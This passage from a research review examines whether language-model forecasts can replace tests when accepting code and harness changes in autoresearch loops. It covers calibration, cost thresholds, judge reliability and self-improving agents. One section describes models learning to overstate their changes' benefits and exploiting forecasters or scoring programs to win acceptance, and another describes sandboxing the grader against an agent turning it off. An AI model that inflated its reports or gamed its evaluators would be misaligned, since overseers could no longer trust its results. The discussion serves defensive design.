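The researchers then kept only the programs with the highest confidence. On MBPP+, a set of 378 simple tasks, this raised the success rate of some models. CodeLlama's rate rose from 46.0% for all its programs to 65.8% for the most confident tenth, and QwenCoder's rose from 65.9% to 80.0% for the most confident quarter. OpenCoder's rate fell from 71.2% for all its programs to 67.4% for the most confident quarter.

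On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks, none of the programs in CodeLlama's or QwenCoder's most confident tenth worked, although the models solved 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks overall. A random tenth would have contained about seven working programs from CodeLlama and nine from QwenCoder. Accepting only CodeLlama's most confident programs would have reduced its success rate to zero on BigCodeBench, but raised it on the other benchmark.

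Other measures of uncertainty were not much better. The researchers tried 17 that use the finished program or repeated attempts, including asking a language model to judge the result. They scored each measure by how often it would rank a randomly chosen faulty program as riskier than a randomly chosen working one. Guessing would score 50%. The best measure for each combination of model and benchmark scored between 60% and 70%, and no single measure was consistently best.

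Rescaling made the confidence calibrated on average, but the rescaled confidence had almost no value for deciding which programs to test. The researchers fitted a curve that converts the model's confidence in each program to an estimated chance of success. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, this improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But giving every program the same confidence, equal to CodeLlama's success rate of 46.0%, would also score 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54).

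Asking for caution didn't solve the problem. The researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". In their example, OpenCoder still wrote a program, which checked for a sum of two squares when the task asked for a difference. Further training to follow instructions also raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its faulty programs from 0.87 to 0.92, and its confidence distinguished faulty programs from working ones no better than before.

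All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to leading models. Larger models could still write fluent but incorrect code, because a program can consist entirely of predictable tokens and solve the wrong problem.

### Finding the doubtful part of an edit

An edit to existing code usually repeats most of the original, so its average token probability is high even if the model was unsure about the one line that matters. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied harness edits) therefore measured confidence by the lowest probability of any single token. It tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on fixing bugs, repairing security flaws and following reviewers' comments.

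The researchers rescaled this confidence with a curve fitted to separate training examples. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly typical case, plus a calculated last column. A bug fix or a response to a comment counted as correct if it matched the human programmer's version exactly. A security repair counted as correct if it removed an automatic checker's warning without triggering another.

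| Kind of edit | Correct edits | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the share of correct edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 34.5% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Repairing security flaws | 72.9% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Following reviewers' comments | 45.9% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For bug fixes, the stated confidence was well calibrated and helped separate good fixes from bad ones. For security repairs, it was almost as well calibrated, but a developer could learn little more from it than the average success rate. For edits responding to reviewers' comments, it helped separate good edits from bad ones but was off by an average of 17 percentage points.

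The average token probability did worse. For several models, rescaling gave every edit nearly the same confidence, so no threshold could separate them. For Llama-3.1-70B on reviewers' comments, the average token probability had a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the score from always stating the average success rate.

The training examples may explain why calibration was so much worse on reviewers' comments. Those for bugs and security flaws came from the same benchmark as the test. Those for comments came from an older, noisier collection that a language model had cleaned, while the test used hand-picked examples that a model had reworded. A calibration curve that fits one collection of edits can be wrong for another, even when the task is the same.

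Lin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to groups of similar edits. This improved calibration further, with the largest gain on reviewers' comments. The method needs enough past examples in every group, and they set the minimum at 50. A new autoresearch loop would not have past examples of its own.

### When does confidence help, and why might it stop?

GPT-5's stated confidence was a useful guide to the accuracy of its benchmark score forecasts. But in *SciPredict*, which tested predictions of experimental results in natural science, models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated. Human experts were more accurate when they were more confident.

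Across the machine-learning studies, a confident prediction deserves more trust when relevant measurements support it. Judges in late searches were right far more often after they saw the results of similar attempts, and Foster and colleagues found a similar pattern when models cited earlier results. Confidence based only on fluent wording or a plausible mechanism is much weaker evidence, even if the judge answers consistently, because it can repeat the same mistake.

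A model can also score well on calibration without being able to predict individual cases. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines agents that state, after each step, their chance of eventually completing a task. It warns that a score pooled over all steps and tasks mixes foresight with the effects of how far along the agent is and how hard the task is. An agent could look well calibrated by stating 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, without knowing which attempts at the same task would fail. A developer choosing between changes to one program needs predictions that distinguish between attempts at the same task.

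Even a forecaster with real insight can lose its calibration during a search, because good changes become rarer. In the AutoSOTA searches, the share of changes that helped fell from 70% at the start to 43% later. A forecaster that was calibrated at the start would later overestimate the chance that a change would help if it kept interpreting evidence the same way.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a change helps are the odds for an average change multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. The odds for an average change fall from 2.33 (0.70/0.30) to 0.75 (0.43/0.57). If the evidence is as strong as before, the correct odds for every change are now 0.32 times the odds the forecaster states.

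| Stated chance that a change will help | Actual chance after the share of good changes falls |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% |

If a gate accepted every change that the forecaster gave an 80% chance of helping, one in five of those changes would at first be harmful or useless. Later, almost half would be, although the forecaster would still rank changes as well as before.

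A team that knows the new success rate can correct this by multiplying the stated odds by 0.32. That correction would not have prevented the late errors in Ji and Ding's test. Most of their pairs contain exactly one successful change, so the falling success rate can't make those choices harder. The judges' evidence had become less useful for identifying which change would work, and rescaling the odds can't supply the missing information. Both problems could occur together in a real loop.

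An ordinary loop doesn't collect the measurements needed to detect the second problem. If the loop runs only the change that the judge prefers, the result shows whether that change helped but not whether the rejected one would have done better. To learn how often the judge's confident verdicts are wrong, the team also has to run some of the rejected changes and repeat the check as the program changes.

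## How accurate must a prediction be before it can replace a test?

The required accuracy depends mainly on the consequences of a wrong prediction. A loop with a selection gate still measures whatever it runs, so the live searches by Ji and Ding could benefit from a judge that was sometimes wrong. An acceptance gate that relies on prediction alone adopts changes without measuring them, and any harmful change it adopts becomes part of the next baseline.

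### The cost rule

Suppose a model predicts that a change will help. Let p be the probability that the prediction is wrong, L the loss from adopting a harmful change, and c the cost of a test that would reliably catch it. Adopting the change untested costs p × L on average, while testing it costs c. A team should therefore skip the test only if

- p × L < c

If a harmful change would cost as much as 20 tests, skipping the test saves money on average only when the chance that the change is harmful is below 5%. A typical experiment in the study by Wang and colleagues cost about $127, so the harmful change would cost about $2,500.

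A team deciding whether to rely on a prediction about a proposed change or run the test can use a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 and applies to classifiers that may decline to answer. Here, declining means running the test. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of such classifiers, describes the usual assumptions that a correct answer carries no penalty and that declining carries a smaller penalty than an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the threshold. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If it is a twentieth, the threshold is 95%.

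A team can also drop a change without testing it. A test is worth running only if the chance that the change helps, multiplied by the gain if it does, exceeds the cost of the test. If a helpful change gains five times the cost of a test and a harmful one loses 20 times that cost, the team should drop changes with less than a 20% chance of helping, adopt those with more than a 95% chance without testing them, and test the rest.

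The loss is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it grows for as long as the change stays in the program. A mistake that a developer reverses the same day may waste fewer resources than a test would use, but one that spoils the baseline for the next 50 experiments may waste as much as it takes to repeat them.

### How the base rate changes the answer

Suppose a predictor is right about 82% of changes, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in the study by Bansal and colleagues, and is equally accurate on helpful and unhelpful ones. If 70 of 100 proposed changes help, a gate that adopts every change the predictor expects to help would adopt, on average, 57.4 of the 70 helpful changes and 5.4 of the 30 others, so about 91% of the adopted changes would help. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller shares of helpful proposals.

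| Share of proposals that help | Share of adopted changes that help | Skipping the test pays if a mistake costs less than | Predictor accuracy needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 11.6 tests | 89% |
| 43% | 77% | 4.4 tests | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 1.5 tests | 99.4% |

These figures are only illustrative because they combine different studies. The 70% and 43% are the early and late success rates in the AutoSOTA searches, and the 10% is a hypothetical rate for a program that is already hard to improve. Bansal and colleagues also don't report whether Opus 5.5 was equally accurate on good and bad changes.

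The last column comes from Bayes' rule. To keep the error rate at 5%, the odds that an adopted change helps must be 19 to 1. When 43% of proposals help, the starting odds are 0.75 to 1, so the prediction has to multiply them by about 25. That takes an accuracy of 96%. The required accuracy rises as fewer proposals help, so no fixed accuracy is good enough for every stage of a search. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar adjustment in ordinary software. A fine-tuned language model gives each change a risk score, and teams can move the cut-off to suit how often their own product has outages.

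### Twenty adoptions in a row

An error rate that looks acceptable for one change may not be acceptable for a long series. This table assumes that errors are independent.

| Error rate per adopted change | Expected mistakes in 20 adoptions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 9% | 1.7 | 83% |
| 23% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 66% | 13.3 | almost 100% |

A model may repeat the same mistake, so that its mistakes come in clusters. The expected number of mistakes is the same as if they were independent, but the chance of having none is higher.

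A program can still improve when some predictions are wrong. At an error rate of 23%, about 15.5 of the 20 changes help and 4.5 do harm. If each good change adds one point, the program gains 11 points when each bad change removes one point, but loses 2.5 when each bad change removes four.

A team that adopts 20 changes and wants at most a 5% chance of any mistake needs an error rate of no more than about 0.26% per change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the overall chance of a mistake for any number of changes. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and divides a fixed error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5%, one of its schedules allows an error rate of 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second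 and 0.012% on the twentieth, and the rates never add up to more than 5%.

They also simulated what happens without such a safeguard. A program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method, and the researchers knew the true effect of every adjustment. In one set of 2,000 simulations, the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems. Each simulation ran for 40 rounds, and in 76.5% of them the program adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. That figure includes changes with no effect, which are less serious than harmful ones. The program relied on a small measurement rather than a forecast, but accepting changes based on noisy forecasts would cause the same problem.

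### Why the highest forecast is usually too high

When a model ranks many candidates, the top one often ranks first partly because the model overestimated it. Suppose each forecast equals the true effect plus an independent error, and that the effects and errors both average zero with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of ten forecasts will average 2.2 points, but the corresponding change will gain only 1.1 points on average. With 100 candidates, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8 points, so adding candidates increases both the gain and the overestimate.

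*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse". *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data partly by fitting random noise in that data. The effect also occurs with measured results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when companies use randomised trials to choose which product changes to launch, the estimated effects of the chosen changes are often too high. So the measured progress of an autoresearch loop that keeps the best of many single runs will also be too high.

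Shrinking every forecast towards the average corrects this overestimate. In the example above, halving each forecast would make the winner's forecast correct on average. Opus 5.5's forecasts need a smaller correction, because the actual changes were about 0.8 times as large as predicted. Under the bell-curve model, the highest of ten Opus 5.5 forecasts would average about 1.34σ, while the actual gain would average 1.08σ.

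Shrinking every forecast by the same factor matters at an acceptance gate, where the size of the forecast determines whether the expected benefit is worth the risk. It doesn't help at a selection gate, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Mudd and colleagues adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, which can change the ranking.

### Good overall agreement and poor choices

A predictor can also look accurate across a whole collection but choose badly within one group of candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) showed this with answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared those scores with the dataset's reference scores.

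The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47 across all the answers. But picking the answer GPT-5 ranked highest for each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and GPT-5's scores reflected this. That raised the overall correlation but didn't help GPT-5 choose between four answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg removed the average for each prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

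The same could happen with forecasts of experiments. A model that can distinguish hard benchmarks from easy ones can predict scores fairly well over many benchmarks, as GPT-5 did in the study by Park and colleagues, without being able to predict which of four changes will do best on a single benchmark.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible improvement |
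|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns are close to each other in every row, as the √R² rule from Bansal and colleagues predicts when the correlation comes from competing candidates. The rule therefore seems to work reasonably well even when its bell-curve assumptions don't hold, and a stronger judge does choose better. But a team that applied the rule to an overall correlation would expect too much.

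A pilot with 24 prompts gave a more extreme result. All the answers to each prompt came from a single model, as the proposals in an autoresearch loop usually do. The overall correlation was 0.70, yet the judge's picks achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. That is a reason for caution, but 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

Easy comparisons inflate the overall correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each group, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between the good answers. Recalibrating the scores also raised the judges' overall correlations, by about 23% on average, but left their choices essentially unchanged.

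Asking for a direct choice between two answers raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. However, in a stricter test that compared every pair among four candidates, this method did worse than scoring each answer separately. A team therefore needs to test its judge on the same kind of choice that the gate requires.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar drop among judges of AI research agents. The judges were less accurate at picking out the one sound piece of work from several flawed ones than from a pair with one flawed piece. Part of that drop is inevitable, since a guess is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. The drop was largest when the judges compared long records of how the agents had worked.

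### Rare harms

When severe harms are rare, a model that calls every change safe is nearly always right. Average accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging how well a model predicts those harms, as it was for judging Finley's tornado forecasts.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, use a better measure. They ranked past code changes at Meta by predicted risk and counted how many of the changes that caused serious incidents they would have stopped by blocking the riskiest ones. Blocking changes at random would catch 5% of incidents for every 5% of changes blocked. The last column is calculated from the published ratios.

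| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by a statistical model | Incidents caught by a fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

The language model is old and had 13 billion parameters, so current models may do better. Without training on past incidents, it caught fewer incidents than the statistical model did.

Even the best figure in the table may not justify skipping a test. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an incident that costs as much as 10,000 tests. The expected loss from an average change is then ten times the cost of a test. If the language model blocks the riskiest half of the changes, the other half contains 11% of the harmful ones, so about one in 4,500 of the remaining changes will cause an incident. The expected loss from each remaining change is 2.2 times the cost of a test, so testing every change is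 still worthwhile. If an incident costs only as much as 2,000 tests, the expected loss falls to 0.44 times the cost of a test, and skipping tests for the safer half saves money.

### Effects outside the target benchmark

A forecast can be correct about one benchmark and miss a change's effects on others. In the study of harness edits, Lin, Liu and colleagues also tried an existing method, Training-Free GRPO, which adds lessons from past attempts to an agent's prompt. It raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 72.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, the success rate fell from 75.2% to 74.2%, and the agent used 11% more tokens.

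A fall of one point is only five tasks and could be due to chance. The extra tokens are a clearer drawback, because the agent reads the added text at every step. An assessment that predicted a gain on Terminal-Bench 2 would have been right, but a developer who read it would have learned about neither effect. A test on Terminal-Bench 2 alone would also have missed the fall on the other benchmark, which is a reason to broaden both assessments and tests.

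### If the proposing model gains from acceptance

The calculations so far assume that forecasts are wrong only because the model lacks information or reasons badly. A model could also learn to overstate the benefits of its changes if its training rewards it whenever a gate accepts one. Training would make optimistic assessments more common because they earn more reward, even if the model had no intention to deceive.

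Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. However, those models gained nothing from an optimistic forecast, so the result is evidence only about unintentional bias.

A penalty for inaccurate forecasts may be too weak to prevent overstatement. Suppose a gate adopts any change that a model says has at least a 95% chance of helping, and the model earns one point per adoption but loses its Brier score multiplied by some weight. If the true chance is 60%, stating 95% raises the expected Brier score by (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 0.12, so the model scores better by stating 60% only if the weight is above about 8. Small exaggerations near the threshold are penalized far less. If the true chance is 90%, the increase is just 0.0025, and the weight would have to exceed 400.

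The team also needs to know a change's outcome to apply the penalty, and it has no measured outcome for a change it didn't test. It could test a random tenth of the adopted changes and make the penalty ten times as large. The average penalty would then be the same as if the team tested every adopted change.

The closest evidence of learned overstatement in written assessments comes from the 2026 study by Lin, Wang and colleagues, in which a proposing model learned to exploit the errors of the forecaster that rewarded it. This evidence is indirect because the forecaster was a separate model, and the researchers didn't train that forecaster to be optimistic. Khan and colleagues made a model's confidence more trustworthy by adding the Brier score to its reward, but that model forecast the speed of existing programs, and its reward didn't depend on whether they were adopted.

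Designers of self-improving systems already plan for the risk. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) assumes that an agent may exploit any weakness in the statistical test that decides on its changes. Lin, Liu and colleagues let their editing agent write only to the harness files, so that it could not turn off the grader or switch to a stronger model. Wu and colleagues likewise put the evaluator and the record of the error budget beyond their agent's reach. We can't infer from these precautions how often trained models would overstate their results.

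The two kinds of error need different remedies. If a model has no incentive to inflate its forecasts, a team can measure the bias and subtract it, as the system built by Xie and colleagues does. But a model that is rewarded when its proposals are accepted can learn to raise its forecasts by the amount subtracted, until every forecast is near the maximum and none is informative. It is safer to have a separate model make the forecasts and to reward the proposing model for measured gains.

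To check whether the model has learned to overstate benefits, a team could have the version from before this training forecast the same changes. If the trained model is more optimistic but no more accurate, and its forecasts cluster just above the threshold, the reward is the likely cause. It would be harder to detect whether the model has learned to omit harms. The harness editor missed eight of every nine regressions without any reward for omitting them, so a model that had learned to omit them might look no worse.

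### When a prediction can be better than a test

The cost rule above assumes a test that always catches a harmful change and never rejects a good one. Real tests are noisy, incomplete and sometimes very expensive, which strengthens the case for prediction. If a test catches a share d of harmful changes and wrongly rejects a share f of good ones, each worth a gain of G, the rule becomes

- skip the test if p × d × L < c + (1 − p) × f × G

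Suppose again that a mistake costs as much as 20 tests and a good change is worth as much as five. If the test catches 80% of harmful changes and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, the acceptable error rate rises from 5% to about 12%. If the test can't detect the harm at all (d = 0), running it wastes money.

Noise can make a single test less reliable than a good forecast. In the road-sign example, the difference between two single runs had a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If a change improves the true score by 0.2 points and each version is run once, the better version will score higher only 68% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 12 runs of each version, or 24 in total. Forecasts with an average accuracy of 82% would not necessarily do better than a single run of each, because models are also less accurate on small changes.

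Strict guarantees require even more observations. A formula from Wu and colleagues gives a number of paired observations that is sure to be enough to confirm an improvement. For an 80% chance of confirming a gain of one percentage point, with a 5% error rate, that number is about 180,000 pairs. At the much stricter error rate for the twentieth test in their schedule, it is about 365,000. The formula is conservative and other tests may need far fewer pairs, but few teams could collect anything close to this many for every small change.

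Prediction is also easier to justify when the alternative is a scarce human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines a risk score, a language model's review and fixed rules to approve low-risk code changes. RADAR has put more than 331,000 changes into use. The changes it reviewed had a third of the reversal rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of serious incidents.

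RADAR handles only changes that look safe to begin with, so much of that difference would exist under any system, and Adams and colleagues don't claim a causal effect. They also report that experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, human review of those changes had a d close to zero. But RADAR still runs automatic validation, so its predictions replace only the human review.

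Sometimes the alternative to relying on a prediction is to block every software change, as Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, does during important periods. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that could identify the safer changes to allow, with a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788 on past changes. If those figures refer to risky changes, the model misses about one in five of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the company loses by delaying all the changes that aren't risky.

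## Where do predictions already decide, and what is still measured?

The research agents described below often use a model's prediction to choose which change to run, but they still use a measured score to choose which to adopt, and none adopts a code edit on a prediction alone. Some untested changes do take effect, such as a lesson that an agent writes into its memory and uses at once, or a combination of edits that passed their tests separately but were not tested together.

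### Scoring thousands of ideas

ForeAgent and Rehearse choose among a handful of candidates at each step, while *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used predictions to choose among thousands. For about a month, the system tried to improve on published methods for three tasks: detecting text written by AI, making language models generate text faster, and working out which agent in a team caused a failure. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4 writing the code.

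A language model reads the record of earlier findings and gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100. They estimate the idea's usefulness (u), its quality (q) and how much the system would learn by exploring it (e). The system then runs the idea with the highest value of

- a × u + b × q + k × e

where the designers set the weights a, b and k. A larger k sends the system towards less familiar ideas. A coding agent implements the chosen idea on top of the published method, and the idea advances to further tests, such as trials on new datasets, only if its measured result beats the baseline. Three human experts also checked the outputs.

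| Task | Ideas | Experiments | Beat the baseline | Successes per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Finding the agent at fault | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Faster text generation | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |

(The last column is calculated from the two before it.)

To see whether the scores helped, Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, and practically none succeeded. If the scores were useless, random ideas would have succeeded as often as the chosen ones, about eight times in the 300 tests, with six of those successes on the task of finding the agent at fault. On each of the other two tasks, 100 failures would be unsurprising even if the scores were useless (a 31% chance for text detection and 53% for text generation). The scores therefore seem to have helped on the task of finding the agent at fault,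 but we can conclude little about the other two.

It is also unclear how many good ideas the system rejected. With no successes in a sample of 300, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, so up to 38 of the roughly 3,800 ideas that never ran might have worked. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing every idea would have taken over 100,000 GPU-hours instead of 20,000, but running any fifth or so of the ideas would have saved about as much compute.

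Implementation mistakes explain part of the low success rate. Human experts examined 300 failed experiments and found that such mistakes had ended about 60% of them early. If those 300 are typical, nearly 5% of the ideas that got a fair test beat the baseline, compared with 1.9% of all the experiments. A model that scores an idea before the code exists can't take into account bugs that the coding agent introduces later.

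At a success rate of 1.9%, the system needed about 53 experiments for each success. That is practical when an experiment takes an hour or so, but Weng and colleagues consider the approach impractical for expensive work such as pretraining a large model. Good forecasts would save the most on expensive experiments, but this kind of forecast isn't yet good enough for them. The successes may also be slightly overstated. The best method for faster text generation gained only 1.9%, and some of that could be luck because it was the best of 312 experiments.

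### Rankings instead of numbers

Adding up scores works well only if a score of 80 means roughly the same thing each time. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having an agent rank ideas rather than score them. The agent, developed at Google, groups its ideas by broad research direction, ranks the groups, then ranks the untested ideas within each one. It takes into account the measured scores of related ideas, how little is known about a direction and how new an idea is.

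Choi and colleagues chose rankings so that the model would not need to make calibrated numerical predictions. That seems sensible, because in the study by Khan and colleagues, the model that ranked GPU kernels best also had the least reliable confidence.

The agent then calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model decides, for each of several parallel trials, whether to pursue a highly ranked direction or a neglected one, and whether to try a highly ranked or a neglected idea within that direction. In the second call, it picks the specific ideas. Separate coding agents implement them, and a fixed program scores the results.

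Before a score enters the record, another model audits it. The auditor discards the result if the program is trivial, does the wrong task or got its score by exploiting the scoring program. If the program is valid but implements a different idea from the one requested, the auditor rewrites the idea to match what ran. Without this correction, a good score could make the wrong idea look promising in every later ranking. The audit also makes the record depend partly on a model's judgment, since a mistaken verdict can remove a genuine result.

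On ten AutoLab benchmark tasks, AIM averaged 67.0% on system optimisation and 55.8% on longer tasks in model development and GPU programming. It beat the strongest competing agent, ScientistOne, by 1.6 and 4.9 points, and reached that agent's best score up to 3.1 times faster. AIM mainly uses the same coding agent as ScientistOne and borrows the structure of its idea generator, so AIM's better management of ideas probably explains much of the gain. But that management includes the rankings, the audits and a planner that divides up the budget, so comparing the two complete systems can't show how much the rankings contributed.

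### Skipping the full training run

DeepScientist and AIM test every idea they choose with a real experiment. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the experiment with a prediction. Its agent uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to build programs for machine-learning competitions. It trains each candidate program for only a few passes through the data, uses the language model to predict the score after full training, and skips full training for candidates with poor predicted scores.

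The language model receives a description of the candidate and the results of its short run. It also receives results from a few other types of model trained on the same dataset, and the score of a standard model trained on the candidate's version of the data. This score helps separate the effect of the candidate's data preparation from the effect of its choice of model.

The agent completed an average of 12.5 rounds of search in a fixed time with the predicted scores and 4.1 without them. It completed 1.8 with neither the predicted scores nor a separate shortcut for debugging. Its final programs also beat more human competitors with the predictions than without them, 47.6% compared with 41.6% on 15 older competitions, and 14.0% compared with 7.4% on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025. These percentages are averages over three runs.

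These predictions start from a partial measurement, as do the choices based on pilot experiments in the study by Foster and colleagues, so they are weak evidence for letting a model skip training altogether. If the model wrongly gives a candidate a low score, the candidate never gets the full run that would reveal the mistake. Kulibaba and colleagues warn that the predictions may become less accurate in longer searches and that the errors could accumulate.

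Their study also found a problem with measured scores. MLE-bench creates its test sets from each competition's original training data, then compares an agent's score with a leaderboard that used different data. Kulibaba and colleagues ran six combinations of agent and model on 15 competitions and also submitted the results to the real Kaggle leaderboards. All six won more medals on MLE-bench than on Kaggle. RD-Agent with o1-preview, for example, won medals in four of the 15 competitions (27%) on MLE-bench and two (13%) on Kaggle. With one run each, those counts are too small for a precise comparison, but MLE-bench scores may overstate how well agents would do in the real competitions.

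### An agent that tests changes to itself

When an agent rewrites its own harness, a bad change can affect every task that follows. Xie and colleagues' system tests every new version, regardless of the predicted result. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also sets an explicit rule for which edits the agent may keep.

They start with a language model in a very simple harness, which has a short set of instructions and basic tools for handling files and running commands. They divide the benchmark into visible tasks, whose logs the agent may study, and hidden tasks, whose logs it never sees. Each round has three stages:

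1. The agent attempts the visible tasks. The system groups the failures by what the test rejected, how the agent's behaviour led to it and what kind of behaviour it was. Two attempts that both ran out of time go into different groups if one was stuck repeating a command and the other was waiting for a download.
2. The same model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. It sees examples of behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier edits. With each edit, it writes down the expected effect and the risk of regressions.
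3. The system tests each edited harness on the visible and hidden tasks. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one. It then merges the accepted edits into the next harness.

The model's impact assessment in the second stage doesn't count towards acceptance. An edit that gains ten passes on the visible tasks but loses one on the hidden tasks is rejected, however much improvement the model predicted.

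Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, whose tasks span several applications. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Benchmark and model | All tasks, first harness | All tasks, final harness | Hidden tasks, first harness | Hidden tasks, final harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 40.5 | 61.9 |
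| Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 | 36.7 | 23.8 | 38.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, GLM-5 | 46.1 | 57.0 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5 | 41.5 | 18.2 | 39.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax M2.5 | 48.6 | 58.9 | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.5 | 52.2 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
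| AppWorld, GLM-5 | 44.4 | 85.0 | 41.1 | 77.8 |

Many of the surviving edits were simple. For example, MiniMax M2.5's final harness for Terminal-Bench 2 includes instructions to create a first version of the required file early, and to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages. The starting harness was so bare that many easy improvements were available, so a team with a mature harness should expect smaller gains.

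The gains also vary a lot in size. GLM-5's gain on AppWorld is far too large to be luck, but its gain on the hidden SWE-bench tasks, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one extra pass in 66 attempts and could be luck.

### What can still get through the gate?

The rule protects only the total number of passes. It allows an edit that fixes six visible tasks and breaks five others, as long as the hidden total doesn't fall. In a typical round of the study by Lin, Liu and colleagues, the harness edits fixed and broke tasks in about that ratio, so a developer who cares about particular tasks would need a rule that protects those tasks specifically.

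Noise can also let useless edits through. The Terminal-Bench 2 results imply 43 visible and 21 hidden tasks, with two attempts at each. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of about a quarter of these tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. An edit that changes nothing would then satisfy the rule about 31% of the time. All the edits in a round are compared with the same results for the current harness, so if that harness had an unlucky run, several useless edits could pass together. More attempts per task would make the rule less likely to admit harmful edits, but useless edits would still often pass by scoring slightly better by chance, unless the rule required a minimum gain.

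Merging edits creates another gap in testing. Two edits can each pass alone and still interfere with each other, as parts of the harness built by Lin, Liu and colleagues did. In the published procedure for Self-Harness, the merged version becomes the new harness before anyone has tested the combination, so adopting it relies on a prediction that edits that pass separately will work together. The next round measures the merged harness, but only as the baseline for further edits, and the procedure has no step for undoing a bad merge.

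Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the accepted edits may suit these benchmarks in particular, and that riskier changes would need a stronger check than a rule about pass rates.

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter check on changes to an agent that controls robots by writing code. Each round begins by fixing the tasks, random seeds, computing budget and scoring method. The system then runs the current version, and an evaluator independent of the proposing model checks the results. The agent diagnoses what limited performance, proposes an edit of restricted scope, and writes down how the edit should work, what else it affects and how it might fail.

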